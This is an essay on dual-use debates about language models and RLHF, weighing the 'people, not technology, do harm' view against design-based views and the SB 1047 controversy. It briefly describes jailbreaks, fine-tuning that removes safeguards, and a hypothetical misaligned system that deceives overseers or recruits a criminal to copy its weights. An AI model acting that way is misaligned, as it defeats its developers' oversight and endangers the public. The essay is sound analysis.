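# Is the Danger in the Technology or in Its Users? Dual-Use Arguments about Language Models and RLHF

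## What dual use means and how a language model gets its behaviour

A technology, method or piece of knowledge is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Nuclear physics is the usual example, because it led to both power stations and bombs. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a newer one. A model that can find a flaw in a program can help one person repair it and another break in. Defenders of such technologies often reply to critics that people do the harm, not the technology. The Arab News column *The real danger isn’t AI, it’s human stupidity* applies this reply to AI, saying that everyone blames the algorithm when a student cheats or a fraudster deceives. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) asked researchers who work on text-generating systems what harm their technology might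 do, and one called the question ridiculous because the same could be asked of matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink.

The reply combines three questions: what caused the harm, who is to blame for it, and where someone could best have prevented it. Answering one does not settle the others, and an example without computers shows why.

In 1982 seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of the painkiller Tylenol that someone had laced with cyanide after they reached the shop shelf. According to the FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994), the packaging met every requirement of the time, but its design gave buyers no visible sign of tampering. So the deaths had at least two causes, the poisoning and a package that hid it. The blame belongs to the poisoner, although prosecutors never charged anyone, as KFF Health News' *Suspect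 In 1982 Tylenol Murders Dies; Case Changed Pill Safety Worldwide* notes. Prevention fell to the manufacturers, because the FDA, the US drug regulator, ordered packaging that would show when someone had opened it. An arrest in Chicago would not have given buyers the same protection, since Time magazine reports that authorities counted 270 tampering incidents across the country over the following month.

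The new packaging helped, but three more people died in 1986 and two in 1991, all from the same kind of two-piece capsule. In 1991 the tampering was visible (cut foil, capsules of the wrong size, mismatched lot numbers), but the victims swallowed the capsules anyway. The FDA considered banning the capsules but decided they were too useful, and proposed sealing each one instead. It also proposed replacing the term "tamper-resistant" with "tamper-evident", as a reminder that no package is tamper-proof and that buyers still have to look for signs of tampering.

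### Two senses of dual use

The term "dual use" comes from arms control. *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* (Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens, 2026) traces it back to a 1993 text on weapons of mass destruction, in which the idea was already taken for granted. In this older sense, a dual-use technology has both civil and military applications, and the term still has that meaning in European Union law. The summary of the EU's export regulation on EUR-Lex, the Union's legal database, lists nuclear materials, lasers, computers and telecommunications equipment among the goods that need a permit. To get one, an exporter has to give details of the end-user and the end-use. Export control therefore depends on both the item and the person who wants it.

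The wider sense of dual use, which contrasts beneficial with harmful uses, developed in biology. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a study of synthetic biology, illustrates the change with an influential 2004 US report on biotechnology and terrorism. The report shifted concern from equipment and materials to research itself, where the same finding could serve bad purposes as well as good ones.

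The two senses do not always cover the same cases. Fraud with a chatbot is harmful but civilian. A scanner that checks soldiers for brain damage from explosions is military, though few people would call it harmful. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens use that scanner to argue that "dual-use" describes a technology but cannot settle whether it is morally good or bad. They argue that a moral judgment requires knowing who uses the technology, for what and in what setting.

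*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) gives a narrower definition for language technology, based on a spring 2022 survey of people who work in the field. Only 48 of the 256 participants completed the survey, nearly all of them in Europe or North America, so the percentages are rough. Its draft definition covered any task that someone can intentionally use for a harmful secondary purpose besides its main application. About 56% agreed with it, but most respondents also found it too vague and wanted to know what counted as a "task" and as "harmful". The final version defines dual use as "malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that were developed without harmful intent", where harm means harm to any group in society, particularly marginalised groups. It excludes unintended side effects, such as translation software reproducing gender stereotypes, and tools whose main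 purpose the researchers already consider harmful, such as software that predicts which offenders will reoffend.

This definition requires a malicious user, so any harm that counts as dual-use is a person's doing. Van Miltenburg prefers an older and broader definition, which counts any unintended consequence of research that makes people's lives worse. His respondents' list therefore includes harms that nobody needs to intend, such as patients losing access to human doctors and prose becoming more uniform because a few models write so much of it. Whether dual-use harm is always the user's doing thus depends on which definition is meant.

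### How developers make a language model

Unlike a hammer, which gets all its properties at once in the factory, a language model gets its properties in stages, sometimes from different organisations. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to write, describes these stages.

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what text it produces from a given input. Training means adjusting those numbers. Developers first collect text from across the internet and clean it, and they can remove some material they consider dangerous at this point. The first and most expensive stage of training is pre-training. The model predicts how a passage continues, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This process takes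 weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Pretraining produces a base model, which holds most of the knowledge the finished system will have. It has picked up chemistry, law and programming, and also the habits of swindlers and propagandists, because its training text contained all of them. A base model is awkward to use because it may answer a question, or it may continue with five more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

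Fine-tuning changes that by training the model further on a much smaller body of data. One form, supervised fine-tuning, uses chosen examples of the output the developers want. Another, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with people comparing answers to the same request and marking the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer a polite refusal over a recipe for nerve gas, the language model becomes more likely to refuse such requests.

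Roughly speaking, a language model gets its abilities from pre-training and its behaviour from fine-tuning, but fine-tuning can add ability too. Developers also reward models for answers that a computer can check, for instance in mathematics and programming, and Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from work done after pre-training.

In the last stage, deployment, the developer or one of its customers builds the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. Two parts of such a system are especially important for safety. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's messages and that the user normally does not see. The filter is a separate program that scans requests and answers and blocks those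 it classes as harmful. An operator can rewrite the system prompt or switch off the filter in minutes, without retraining the model.

### Capability, disposition and access

This process gives a model both capabilities and trained dispositions, which are easy to confuse. A model's capabilities are what it can do under some prompt or after some further training, while its trained dispositions are what it tends to do when asked, including what it refuses. When a model declines to write malicious software, a user cannot tell from the refusal alone whether it is unable to write it or able but trained to decline.

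A model's behaviour also depends on the filters and other measures around it. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how its safeguards passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic said that the safeguards on Fable 5 triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, likewise describes them as two configurations of one model. An ordinary user and a vetted defender can thus ask the same question of products built on the same weights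 and get help of very different quality. The ordinary user learns almost nothing from a rerouted answer about what the underlying model can do.

Comparing a language model to a hammer leaves out the model's trained disposition. Both have capabilities, and people can restrict access to both, but developers have also trained the model to respond differently to different requests before any user sends one.

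How much that earlier work still constrains users depends on who holds the weights. A closed model stays on servers run by its developer or a partner, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can watch for abuse, change the filters and withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, and run or retrain it on their own hardware. The stricter label "open source" usually requires the training code and data as well, and few well-known open models meet that standard. Some arrangements fall between closed and open-weight, as when OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-5 private but let customers fine-tune the model through its interface.

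Publishing weights is irreversible, because a hosting site can delete its own copy but not the copies people have already made. Whoever runs one of those copies chooses the system prompt and whether to use a filter. Someone could in principle steal closed weights and run them the same way, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

### Who shapes the outcome, and how it goes wrong

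At least four parties can therefore affect what a model does. The developer picks the data, sets the goals of fine-tuning and decides how to release the model. A later fine-tuner, who might be a medical software firm or a criminal, alters a model that someone else paid for. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning costs far less, and some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. The user writes the request. The fourth party is the model itself when it runs as an agent, using tools such as a web browser to work towards a goal through many steps with little human supervision.

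The slogan that people do the harm includes only the user and the model, and it presents the model as an inert tool. A defender can correctly answer that developers and fine-tuners are people too. That may save the slogan as a claim about blame, but the slogan then gives no reason to leave the makers of the technology alone, which is usually the point of saying it. The people who get hurt may not be users, developers or fine-tuners. One of van Miltenburg's respondents wrote that nobody is forced to use AI, and van Miltenburg answered that almost all the harms on the list come from other people's use of it.

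Harms also differ in whether anybody intends them, and Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort them on this basis in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper. Misuse is harm that a user causes on purpose, as when a hacker gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure. In an accident (the paper's term is "mistake"), the system causes harm without knowing that it will. For example, an agent that manages a power grid overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, such as by giving confident answers that it has learned are false but that satisfy its human overseers. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly enough to include even a bias picked up in training, and the word does not imply anything like human malice.

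They add another group, structural risks, for harms that arise among many people and systems and that changing any single one would not have prevented. They also warn that the groups overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its weights to another computer, which would be both misalignment and misuse.

The slogan fits misuse best, because accidents and misalignment can happen without an ill-intentioned user. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment by what the developer did not want, so their scheme leaves out the developer who sets out to build a harmful model and succeeds. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) calls a system aligned when it is "trying" to behave as its developer intends, and points out that alignment in this sense could make a system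 more dangerous if that is what the developer wants.

A remedy for misalignment can make misuse worse, even when the developer means well. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that if a future AI agent with general intelligence reliably does what people want, it is less likely to cause a catastrophe on its own but more useful to someone planning one. They hold that alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, but that many current methods and foreseeable improvements plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. This is a theoretical argument about systems that do not yet exist. To limit the danger, they suggest more robust models, techniques for containing a model whatever its aims, and above all good governance.

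## The case that people, not the technology, are the danger

In a 2014 paper called "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill", the philosopher Joseph Pitt defends the value-neutrality thesis, the claim that artefacts carry no values of their own, so moral judgment applies only to the people who make and use them. Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis, but it is popular elsewhere. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, cites a remark attributed to the linguist Noam Chomsky that technology is like a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry makes the same point with GPS, which began as a military system for launching nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas.

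### Pitt's argument

Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a state of affairs they prefer, and this endorsement moves them to act. A person who values safety, for example, wants fewer accidents and acts to prevent them. Pitt argues that if artefacts contained values, people could find those values by examining the artefacts, and that nobody can do so.

Pitt's example is a well-known but disputed story that a New York planner built some overpasses low so that buses, and the Black passengers who relied on them, could not reach the beaches. Pitt imagines looking for the planner's values in the blueprint. It gives the height of the overpass and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing marks one number as a human value and the other as a mere measurement. Pitt has no more success with the finished bridge, which consists of bricks and stone, and asks what colour the values are and how much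 they weigh.

Pitt also asks whose values an artefact would contain. A university president may see the football stadium as a symbol of prestige, while the players see the same building as a step towards a professional career. Pitt concludes that values belong to people. Designers have aims, and every decision to build or use something involves preferring one outcome to another, but that preference belongs to whoever made the decision.

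Pitt's argument depends largely on how he defines a value. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, objects that if a value is an endorsement, objects cannot have values by definition, so searching the blueprint could never have found one. Miller prefers to define a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, which leaves open whether objects can have values. Heyndels agrees that Pitt assumes what needs proving, and adds that a value is the thing people endorse, such as fairness, and not their act of endorsing it. Miller also objects that Pitt confuses whether a value is present with whether anyone can detect it, but suggests that Pitt, as a pragmatist, could reply that a distinction means nothing unless it has some tangible effect on people's lives.

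Even if Miller and Heyndels are right, a bridge or a gun cannot deserve blame, because it makes no decisions. The gun slogan relies only on this more modest philosophical claim.

### The gun slogan, premise by premise

"Guns don't kill people, people kill people" is a slogan of American gun-rights campaigners. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *On Guns and other Devices*, treats it as the popular form of the neutral-tool view and notes that the National Rifle Association combines it with a demand for no gun control. Getting from the slogan to the demand takes several steps, and each answers one of the three questions about cause, blame and prevention:

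1. A gun shoots nobody until a person fires it. (Cause)
2. Only something that can make decisions can deserve blame, and a gun makes none. (Blame)
3. So the blame for a shooting belongs to a person. (Blame, from 1 and 2)
4. The way to prevent a harm is to act on whoever deserves the blame for it. (Prevention)
5. So the law should act on people who might shoot, and leave guns alone. (Prevention, from 3 and 4)

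Premise 1 is true for deliberate shootings, but it shows only that the decision to shoot is one cause of the death, which may also have required the gun. In *Time to Re-Think a Bad Slogan*, the ethicist DeCosse grants that the shooter chooses to kill, but replies that nobody ever said the gun kills on its own. DeCosse adds that owning a gun can change a person's habits and inclinations, for better or worse. If it does, the gun may also be one of the causes of the decision.

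Premise 2 is the modest claim that remains after the objections to Pitt, and few people would dispute it. The argument needs premise 4 to get from blame to policy, but campaigners rarely state it. The Tylenol poisonings are a counterexample to premise 4, because changing the package protected people even though the poisoner was entirely to blame.

### The version for AI

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, an image collection that helped start the current wave of AI, gave a much-quoted statement of the neutral-tool view in a spring 2024 interview: "tools don't have independent values—their values are human values". The interview appeared in *Issues in Science and Technology* as "AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values". Asked about the future, Li said that its dangers and hopes depend on people, and that when she feels low it is because of people, not the technology.

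Li's sentence still circulates, and the technology site TechRadar made it the quote of the day in August (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Tools don't have independent values — their values are human values*). Li has kept to this view. Zhao (2025) reports her saying that AI is and will remain a tool, with the steering wheel in human hands.

Li uses the idea differently from the gun slogan, however. In the interview's next sentence, she said that people therefore need to be responsible developers and governors of the technology. If a tool's values are human values, they include those of the humans who built it. Li's example of a trustworthy product is ibuprofen, which most people take without knowing how it works, because researchers and public bodies have studied, evaluated and standardised it. She wants the public sector to evaluate AI in the same way. Li thus supports a form of control on the technology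 itself while holding that all the values involved are human.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whose work helped establish pre-training followed by fine-tuning, puts the responsibility on users. His submission on a California bill, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), describes an AI model as general-purpose software, like a word processor, a calculator or a web browser. The creator of a model, like the creator of a word processor, cannot ensure that nobody uses it for harm. Nobody expects Microsoft to read every letter written in Word in case one is a blackmail note. If the law made creators liable anyway, Howard argues, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could afford to make such tools.

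The comparison had already caused a quarrel in 2023, when Mike Solana, of the investment firm Founders Fund, likened Microsoft's Bing Chat to a text editor. He was responding to evidence, published by the researcher Gary Marcus, that people could get the chatbot to write misinformation with fake references. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, interprets Solana as meaning that someone who deliberately breaks a tool's filters has only themselves to blame. It finds some truth in that but argues that the comparison fails, because a text editor cannot produce persuasive falsehoods cheaply and in bulk. Chatbots also come without a manual, since even their makers cannot list the ways they fail.

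The first objection is stronger. A language model can write a blackmail note, supplying a skill the blackmailer lacks, whereas Word only helps with the typing. The developer of a closed model can also scan every request, while Microsoft does not inspect documents on a customer's laptop. Howard's comparison works better for open-weight models, which are the ones he was defending.

### "Regulate uses, not the technology"

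SB 1047, the bill that Howard opposed, turned the neutral-tool view into a dispute over law. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, wrote it to make developers of the largest models responsible for preventing catastrophes. It required safety assessments and the ability to shut a model down, and it covered harms such as $500 million in damage. After amendments, it applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Brookings notes that this exempted small businesses, start-ups and academics. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), opponents predicted that it would hamper innovation by regulating how developers make models instead of the harms from using them.

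Andrew Ng, who founded the research group Google Brain, argued in TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024) that lawmakers should regulate applications rather than technology. His example was an electric motor, which can go into a blender, an electric vehicle, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor's maker cannot guarantee that nobody will build the bomb, just as a pencil maker cannot guarantee that nobody will write something illegal. He concluded that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than its motor, because most of the benefit or harm depends on the application.

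Ng had gone further in a letter to readers earlier that year, *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California’s Proposed AI Law is Bad*. He argued that if the law held motor makers liable for harmful uses, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. That might stop some guided bombs, but the world would also lose blenders and dialysis machines. Ng took from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor the principle that safety is a property of applications, not models. He also wrote that beneficial uses of AI vastly outnumber harmful ones, and that developers have no known way to stop someone from fine-tuning an open model to undo its RLHF.

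Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had held the same view for years. The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021) quotes him as "generally in favour of regulating a particular application rather than a technology". In July 2024, LeCun praised Ng's argument in a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced, and said that the bill would essentially kill open-source AI. Anjney Midha of the investment firm a16z objected that even with the $100 million threshold, the bill regulated "the model layer itself" and not malicious uses. An op-ed in the Los Angeles Times (2024) called for holding people accountable for using AI for nefarious purposes, and argued that developers could not foresee and prevent every misuse.

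Li (2024) also opposed the bill in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*. She argued that it would make a model's original developer liable for misuse alongside the person responsible, even though no developer can predict every use. She feared that a compulsory "kill switch" would make programmers reluctant to build on models that someone could shut down. She wrote that she was not against governing AI.

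Some of this rested on a disputed reading of the bill. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus told Li that her account of developer liability did not match his understanding of the text. The Carnegie Endowment explains that the amended version required the attorney general to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan and the developer's efforts to reduce risk. A careful developer would therefore have been in a better position than a careless one, even if someone misused both their models. Anthropic wanted to go further. The Nation (2024) describes the company's proposal to let developers write their own safety plans and to make them share liability only if a plan fell below good practice in a way that materially contributed to a catastrophe.

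Ng and Li showed that no developer can guarantee harmless use, which is a good reason to object to a law that requires such a guarantee. It is a weak reason to object to a law that requires precautions, as the FDA's packaging rules did.

Ng's central example, the blender, also supports more regulation than it first seems to. Rules about blenders bind the manufacturer, whatever the cook intends. Ng accepts bans on whole classes of applications, such as certain munitions. He defines an application as an implementation of a technology for particular customer needs, which includes ChatGPT, because OpenAI built a model into a product for customers. Regulating applications is therefore compatible with strict rules for chatbots, but not with rules for the models inside them. People in the 2024 debate often confused regulating applications with punishing those who misuse them, which is a different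 demand.

It is harder to separate a model from its applications when one product has thousands of uses. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee doubted that sector-by-sector liability could work for a system that helps with drug discovery in one conversation and hacking in another (openparliament.ca).

The California legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* quotes his objection that the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting. Ng's argument is similar.

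### The argument in 2026

LeCun has since left Meta and made the case more broadly. In a June 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he attacked the idea that AI is "intrinsically dangerous" and that governments should limit access to it because bad people will misuse it. He thinks others have greatly overstated the danger from cyberattacks and recipes for biological weapons, and he compared limits on access to restricting the printing press in the 15th century. The United States was blocking foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models that same month, and LeCun responded, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no" (TechCentral.ie, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, 2026).

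The printing press is a better comparison than the hammer for a technology that spreads knowledge, but a press only copies what somebody has written. LeCun himself said in the UN speech that language models can invent new things in coding and mathematics, and coding is the skill a hacker needs.

LeCun's case for open models conflicts with value-neutrality. He told the UN that no AI system is unbiased, and that a few companies' closed models would therefore endanger democracy and cultural diversity if they came to filter everyone's information. On Pitt's view, an AI system cannot be biased, unless "biased" describes only the companies. LeCun wants free access to the technology even though he believes it carries values. Li believes that tools have no values of their own, but still wants public bodies to evaluate them.

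John Chisholm argued in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* that the law already covers most of what people fear from AI. The Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market organisation, published the piece in October 2026. Fraud and breaking into a computer are crimes whether or not the perpetrator uses AI. Wire-fraud and identity-theft statutes apply to deepfakes and cloned voices, civil-rights law applies to algorithms that select job applicants, and negligence law applies to both the developers of AI and the businesses that deploy it. Chisholm prefers this body of law to a new AI statute because judges develop it case by case from real disputes, while legislators would have to guess at harms in advance.

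Chisholm's position is more moderate than the slogan. As he describes it, existing law already covers more than the user's conduct, since negligence and product liability can make a company pay for a badly designed product. He also allows for new rules before anyone gets hurt, provided that lawmakers name the danger, show why current law falls short and tailor the remedy to it. Supporters of SB 1047 could accept that standard and argue that they had met it. The disagreement would then be about catastrophic harm, where courts could learn from a real case only after severe damage had been done.

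### From blame to controls

Even if only people can deserve blame, we can't infer from this whether controls on the technology work. To show that controls fail, defenders of this view need evidence about the controls, and the better defenders offer it.

They argue that restrictions on a general-purpose tool burden many harmless users and stop few harmful ones. Chisholm gives the example of drones, which US rules keep within sight of their operators unless the operator gets a waiver. Large companies such as Amazon can afford to seek approval more easily than start-ups can. The public also notices the harm done by restrictions less than it notices accidents. A drug that kills a patient makes headlines, but when a drug is delayed, nobody can identify the patients it would have saved. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *It Is Impossible to Human-Proof AI Models* applies the same reasoning to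 speech, arguing that controls tight enough to prevent every objectionable output would also suppress useful ones.

Ng supports the other half of the claim, that controls stop few wrongdoers, by pointing out that people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Chisholm cites the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers with seat belts and other compulsory safety equipment drove more aggressively, which cancelled much of the benefit. Even on Peltzman's account, however, the equipment did some good.

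The argument now depends on how many harmful uses a control prevents, how much damage they would have done, and how much the control burdens harmless users. Suppose that a million people use a model and 100 of them intend harm. A control stops 50 of the 100 but also inconveniences one in every hundred harmless users, or about 10,000 people. If the 50 would have posted fake restaurant reviews, the control is probably not worth having. If just one of them would have caused $500 million in damage, it is worth having unless it costs each inconvenienced user more than $50,000.

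The defenders' reply is therefore strong for common, minor harms and much weaker for rare, enormous ones, the kind SB 1047 addressed. Its strength also depends on how the control treats people it catches by mistake. Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 passed some harmless requests to a weaker model, which is a smaller burden than a refusal. It depends, too, on whether a blocked wrongdoer can get the same help elsewhere. If another model gives that help with no filter, the control may prevent almost no harm while still burdening harmless users.

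Open-weight models increase both the benefits of release and the risks. Students, academics and small companies build on them, so a law that discouraged a big company from releasing one would affect many people whom the $100 million threshold officially exempted. But users can also remove the safeguards. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, a lifelong supporter of open source who defended the bill, gave the example of people using an open-source model to generate child pornography on a massive scale, in breach of the developer's terms (Bengio, 2024). Ng argues that developers should not be held liable, because RLHF is easy to remove and they cannot prevent it. But this is equally a reason to examine a model before its release, after which the developer has no control over it.

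Meta argued against SB 1047 by saying that many companies and people help build an AI system, so responsibility should not necessarily lie with whoever trained the model. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* accepts this when someone retrains a model on their own computer to misuse it, but replies that nearly everyone uses AI through an app or website from the company that made the model and fully controls it.

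## The case that danger can be built into a technology's design

The political theorist Langdon Winner made famous the low overpasses in which Pitt looked for values. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Winner argues that people settle some political questions through the things they build, much as legislators settle others through laws. He grants that it seems foolish to blame steel and plastic for what people do, but argues that anyone who looks only at how a thing is used will miss such decisions.

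Winner's best-known example is the overpasses above the Long Island parkways of Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s. About 200 of them were unusually low, and some had only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too little for the twelve-foot buses of the time. Winner believes that Moses, who also vetoed a railway extension to the public park at Jones Beach, meant to keep poor and Black bus passengers away from it. Winner concludes that the overpasses built a social inequality into the landscape.

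### The dispute over the bridges

The evidence for Moses's motive is thin. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, and *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (Brasuell, 2021) notes that Caro's only source was Moses's associate Sidney Shapiro. *Do Politics have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) objects that American parkways of the time barred buses and lorries anyway, and that Black New Yorkers could reach the Long Island beaches by other routes. The sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper printed a bus timetable to rebut Winner.

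Later measurements favour Winner's account. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning who had doubted the story, compared 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period and found that Moses's were substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives the average clearance of the Southern State bridges as 107.6 inches eastbound, just under nine feet, and concludes that Moses probably meant to keep people out.

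The low height of the bridges does not prove a motive, and the bridges kept out no additional buses while the ban was in force. But they made the exclusion of buses harder to reverse. A later official could have lifted the ban with a signature, but would also have had to rebuild the bridges to let buses through.

Winner's argument does not depend on the Moses example, because he also gives the example of Cyrus McCormick II, who spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for a Chicago factory in the mid-1880s. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, but unskilled men could run them, so McCormick could get rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union. He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone.

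Nobody had a plan like that for the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California began developing in the late 1940s. It saved growers roughly five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

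These cases show that a design can favour some people over others whatever its users intend. Someone who accepts the value-neutrality thesis can agree and still say that the harvester had effects but no values. Iba concedes as much in the title of *All Technology is Value-neutral, but Not Always Beneficial* (2014), and insists that "it is always the human doing that should be the focus of critique". That focus suits the case of McCormick, who wanted to break a union and bought machines to do it. It suits the harvester less well, because the farmers who bought one were only trying to pick tomatoes cheaply. That leaves the people who decided what the university should develop, and lawyers for a group of farmworkers sued the university over its research. But criticising them means objecting to which machines get built, and the value-neutrality thesis was supposed to make such objections unnecessary.

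### Technologies that require a certain kind of authority

The harvester's designers could have built something smaller. Winner's stronger claim is that some technologies give designers no such choice, and that a society that adopts them also adopts a form of authority. Friedrich Engels argued in 1872 that a cotton mill would need strict discipline even if its workers owned it, because the steam engine set the pace for everyone. Others make a weaker claim, that a technology can suit a political arrangement without requiring it. In Winner's time, for example, advocates of solar power argued that it suited democracy because small communities could run it themselves.

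The atomic bomb is Winner's clearest case of a technology that requires a particular political arrangement. It is so lethal that any state that has one, democratic or not, must keep it under a rigid, centralised chain of command. Democracies must then try to stop that kind of control from spreading to the rest of public life.

The neutralist can point out that Winner means practical necessity, not logical necessity. A government could leave its bombs unguarded but guards them because it fears theft and accidents, so the chain of command comes from human wishes combined with physical facts about the bomb. This is correct, but almost everyone has those wishes, so a government with the bomb still has very little choice. The example shows that accepting a technology can commit a society to institutions it would not otherwise have wanted, but not that complex technologies generally do so. Winner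 leaves open whether railways and factories need their hierarchies or merely work well with them.

### The person and the gun together

The sociologist Bruno Latour and the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek ask who is acting when someone uses a technology. As Joerges summarises it, Latour's answer is that things have power only in combination with other things and people. An automatic door does not obstruct someone with free hands, but it does obstruct a removal man carrying a box, and it would obstruct a millionaire carrying one just as much. By the same reasoning, a person with a gun is a different agent from the person alone or the gun alone.

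Verbeek uses this idea against the gun slogan in a passage that Miller quotes. He argues that a gun changes a quarrel by making the person holding it a potential gunman and the adversary a potential victim. He accepts that people are responsible for what they do, but attributes the act of shooting to the person and the gun together.

A gun lets a person do things they otherwise could not. Whether carrying one also changes what they feel inclined to do is a psychological question, and individual experience varies. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years of military service in a non-combat role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero, and knew he would eventually pull the trigger if he kept carrying it.

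A neutralist would say that the gun caused Canada's feeling, but that the decision to fire would still have been his. If so, the slogan is still right about blame. But if many people react as Canada did, the number of guns affects how many people decide to shoot. Latour and Verbeek give a reason to look for this effect, but their argument cannot establish how large it is.

### How a technology changes the cost of harm

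The philosopher David Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, starts from the ordinary economic idea that people do more of something when it takes less money, time or effort, or becomes less unpleasant. His argument does not assume that technology changes anyone's character. A theatre lover who lives three hours from New York may settle for local shows until a fast train cuts the journey to one hour. She then goes to Broadway, although her tastes are the same.

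The same reasoning applies to wrongdoing. Morrow suggests treating a person's conscience as a further cost that applies only to unethical acts. The person then does wrong when

gain − cost of the act − cost to conscience > 0.

Suppose that 1,000 people could each add $300 to an insurance claim by forging a receipt, and leave aside the risk of getting caught. A convincing forgery takes ten hours, and they value their time at $20 an hour, so the work costs them $200. The amount they would need on top of that to overcome their scruples ranges evenly from nothing to $1,000. Forgery is worthwhile for the 100 people who would need less than $100.

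A new program cuts the work to one hour and the cost to $20. Forgery is now worthwhile for anyone with scruples below $280, and 280 people do it. The insurer's losses rise from $30,000 to $84,000, although everyone is as honest as before.

The calculation also works in reverse. Suppose the program's maker adds a safeguard that a determined forger can get round with four extra hours of work. The cost rises to $100 and the number of forgers falls to 200. The safeguard has failed to stop most of them, but it has prevented 80 forgeries. So although people keep finding jailbreaks, as Ng points out, a safeguard may still prevent harm if defeating it takes effort.

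A neutralist can reasonably reply to the forgery example that all 280 people did something wrong, and Morrow would accept this. He defines value-neutrality strictly, as the claim that an invention can do more harm than good only if people have preferences that deserve condemnation or act out of ignorance. By that definition even the Nazi gas chambers might count as neutral, since nobody would have built them without such preferences. To refute the thesis, he needs an invention that does more harm than good even when the people using it are decent and informed.

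Morrow gives fishing as an example. Suppose ten boats share a fishery that replaces 120 tonnes of fish a year. With simple gear, each boat can catch at most 10 tonnes, so the stock is safe even if nobody holds back. With industrial gear, each can catch 50. The fishery would last if every boat stopped at 12 tonnes. But if the other nine each take 50, a skipper who stops at 12 only reduces the total from 500 tonnes to 462. The stock still collapses, and the skipper has lost income for nothing. With the new gear, ordinary self-interest leads to disaster for all ten. Morrow makes a similar argument about television, which offers an easy evening now but displaces activities that would do people more good in the long run, such as learning an instrument.

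One could object that refusing to sacrifice for the common good is a vice. Morrow replies that morality does not require people to give up their own interests when doing so would achieve almost nothing. He adds that even if these failings are vices, nearly everyone has them, so blaming them for the harm is like blaming the human body's vulnerability to poison for the effects of a toxic insecticide.

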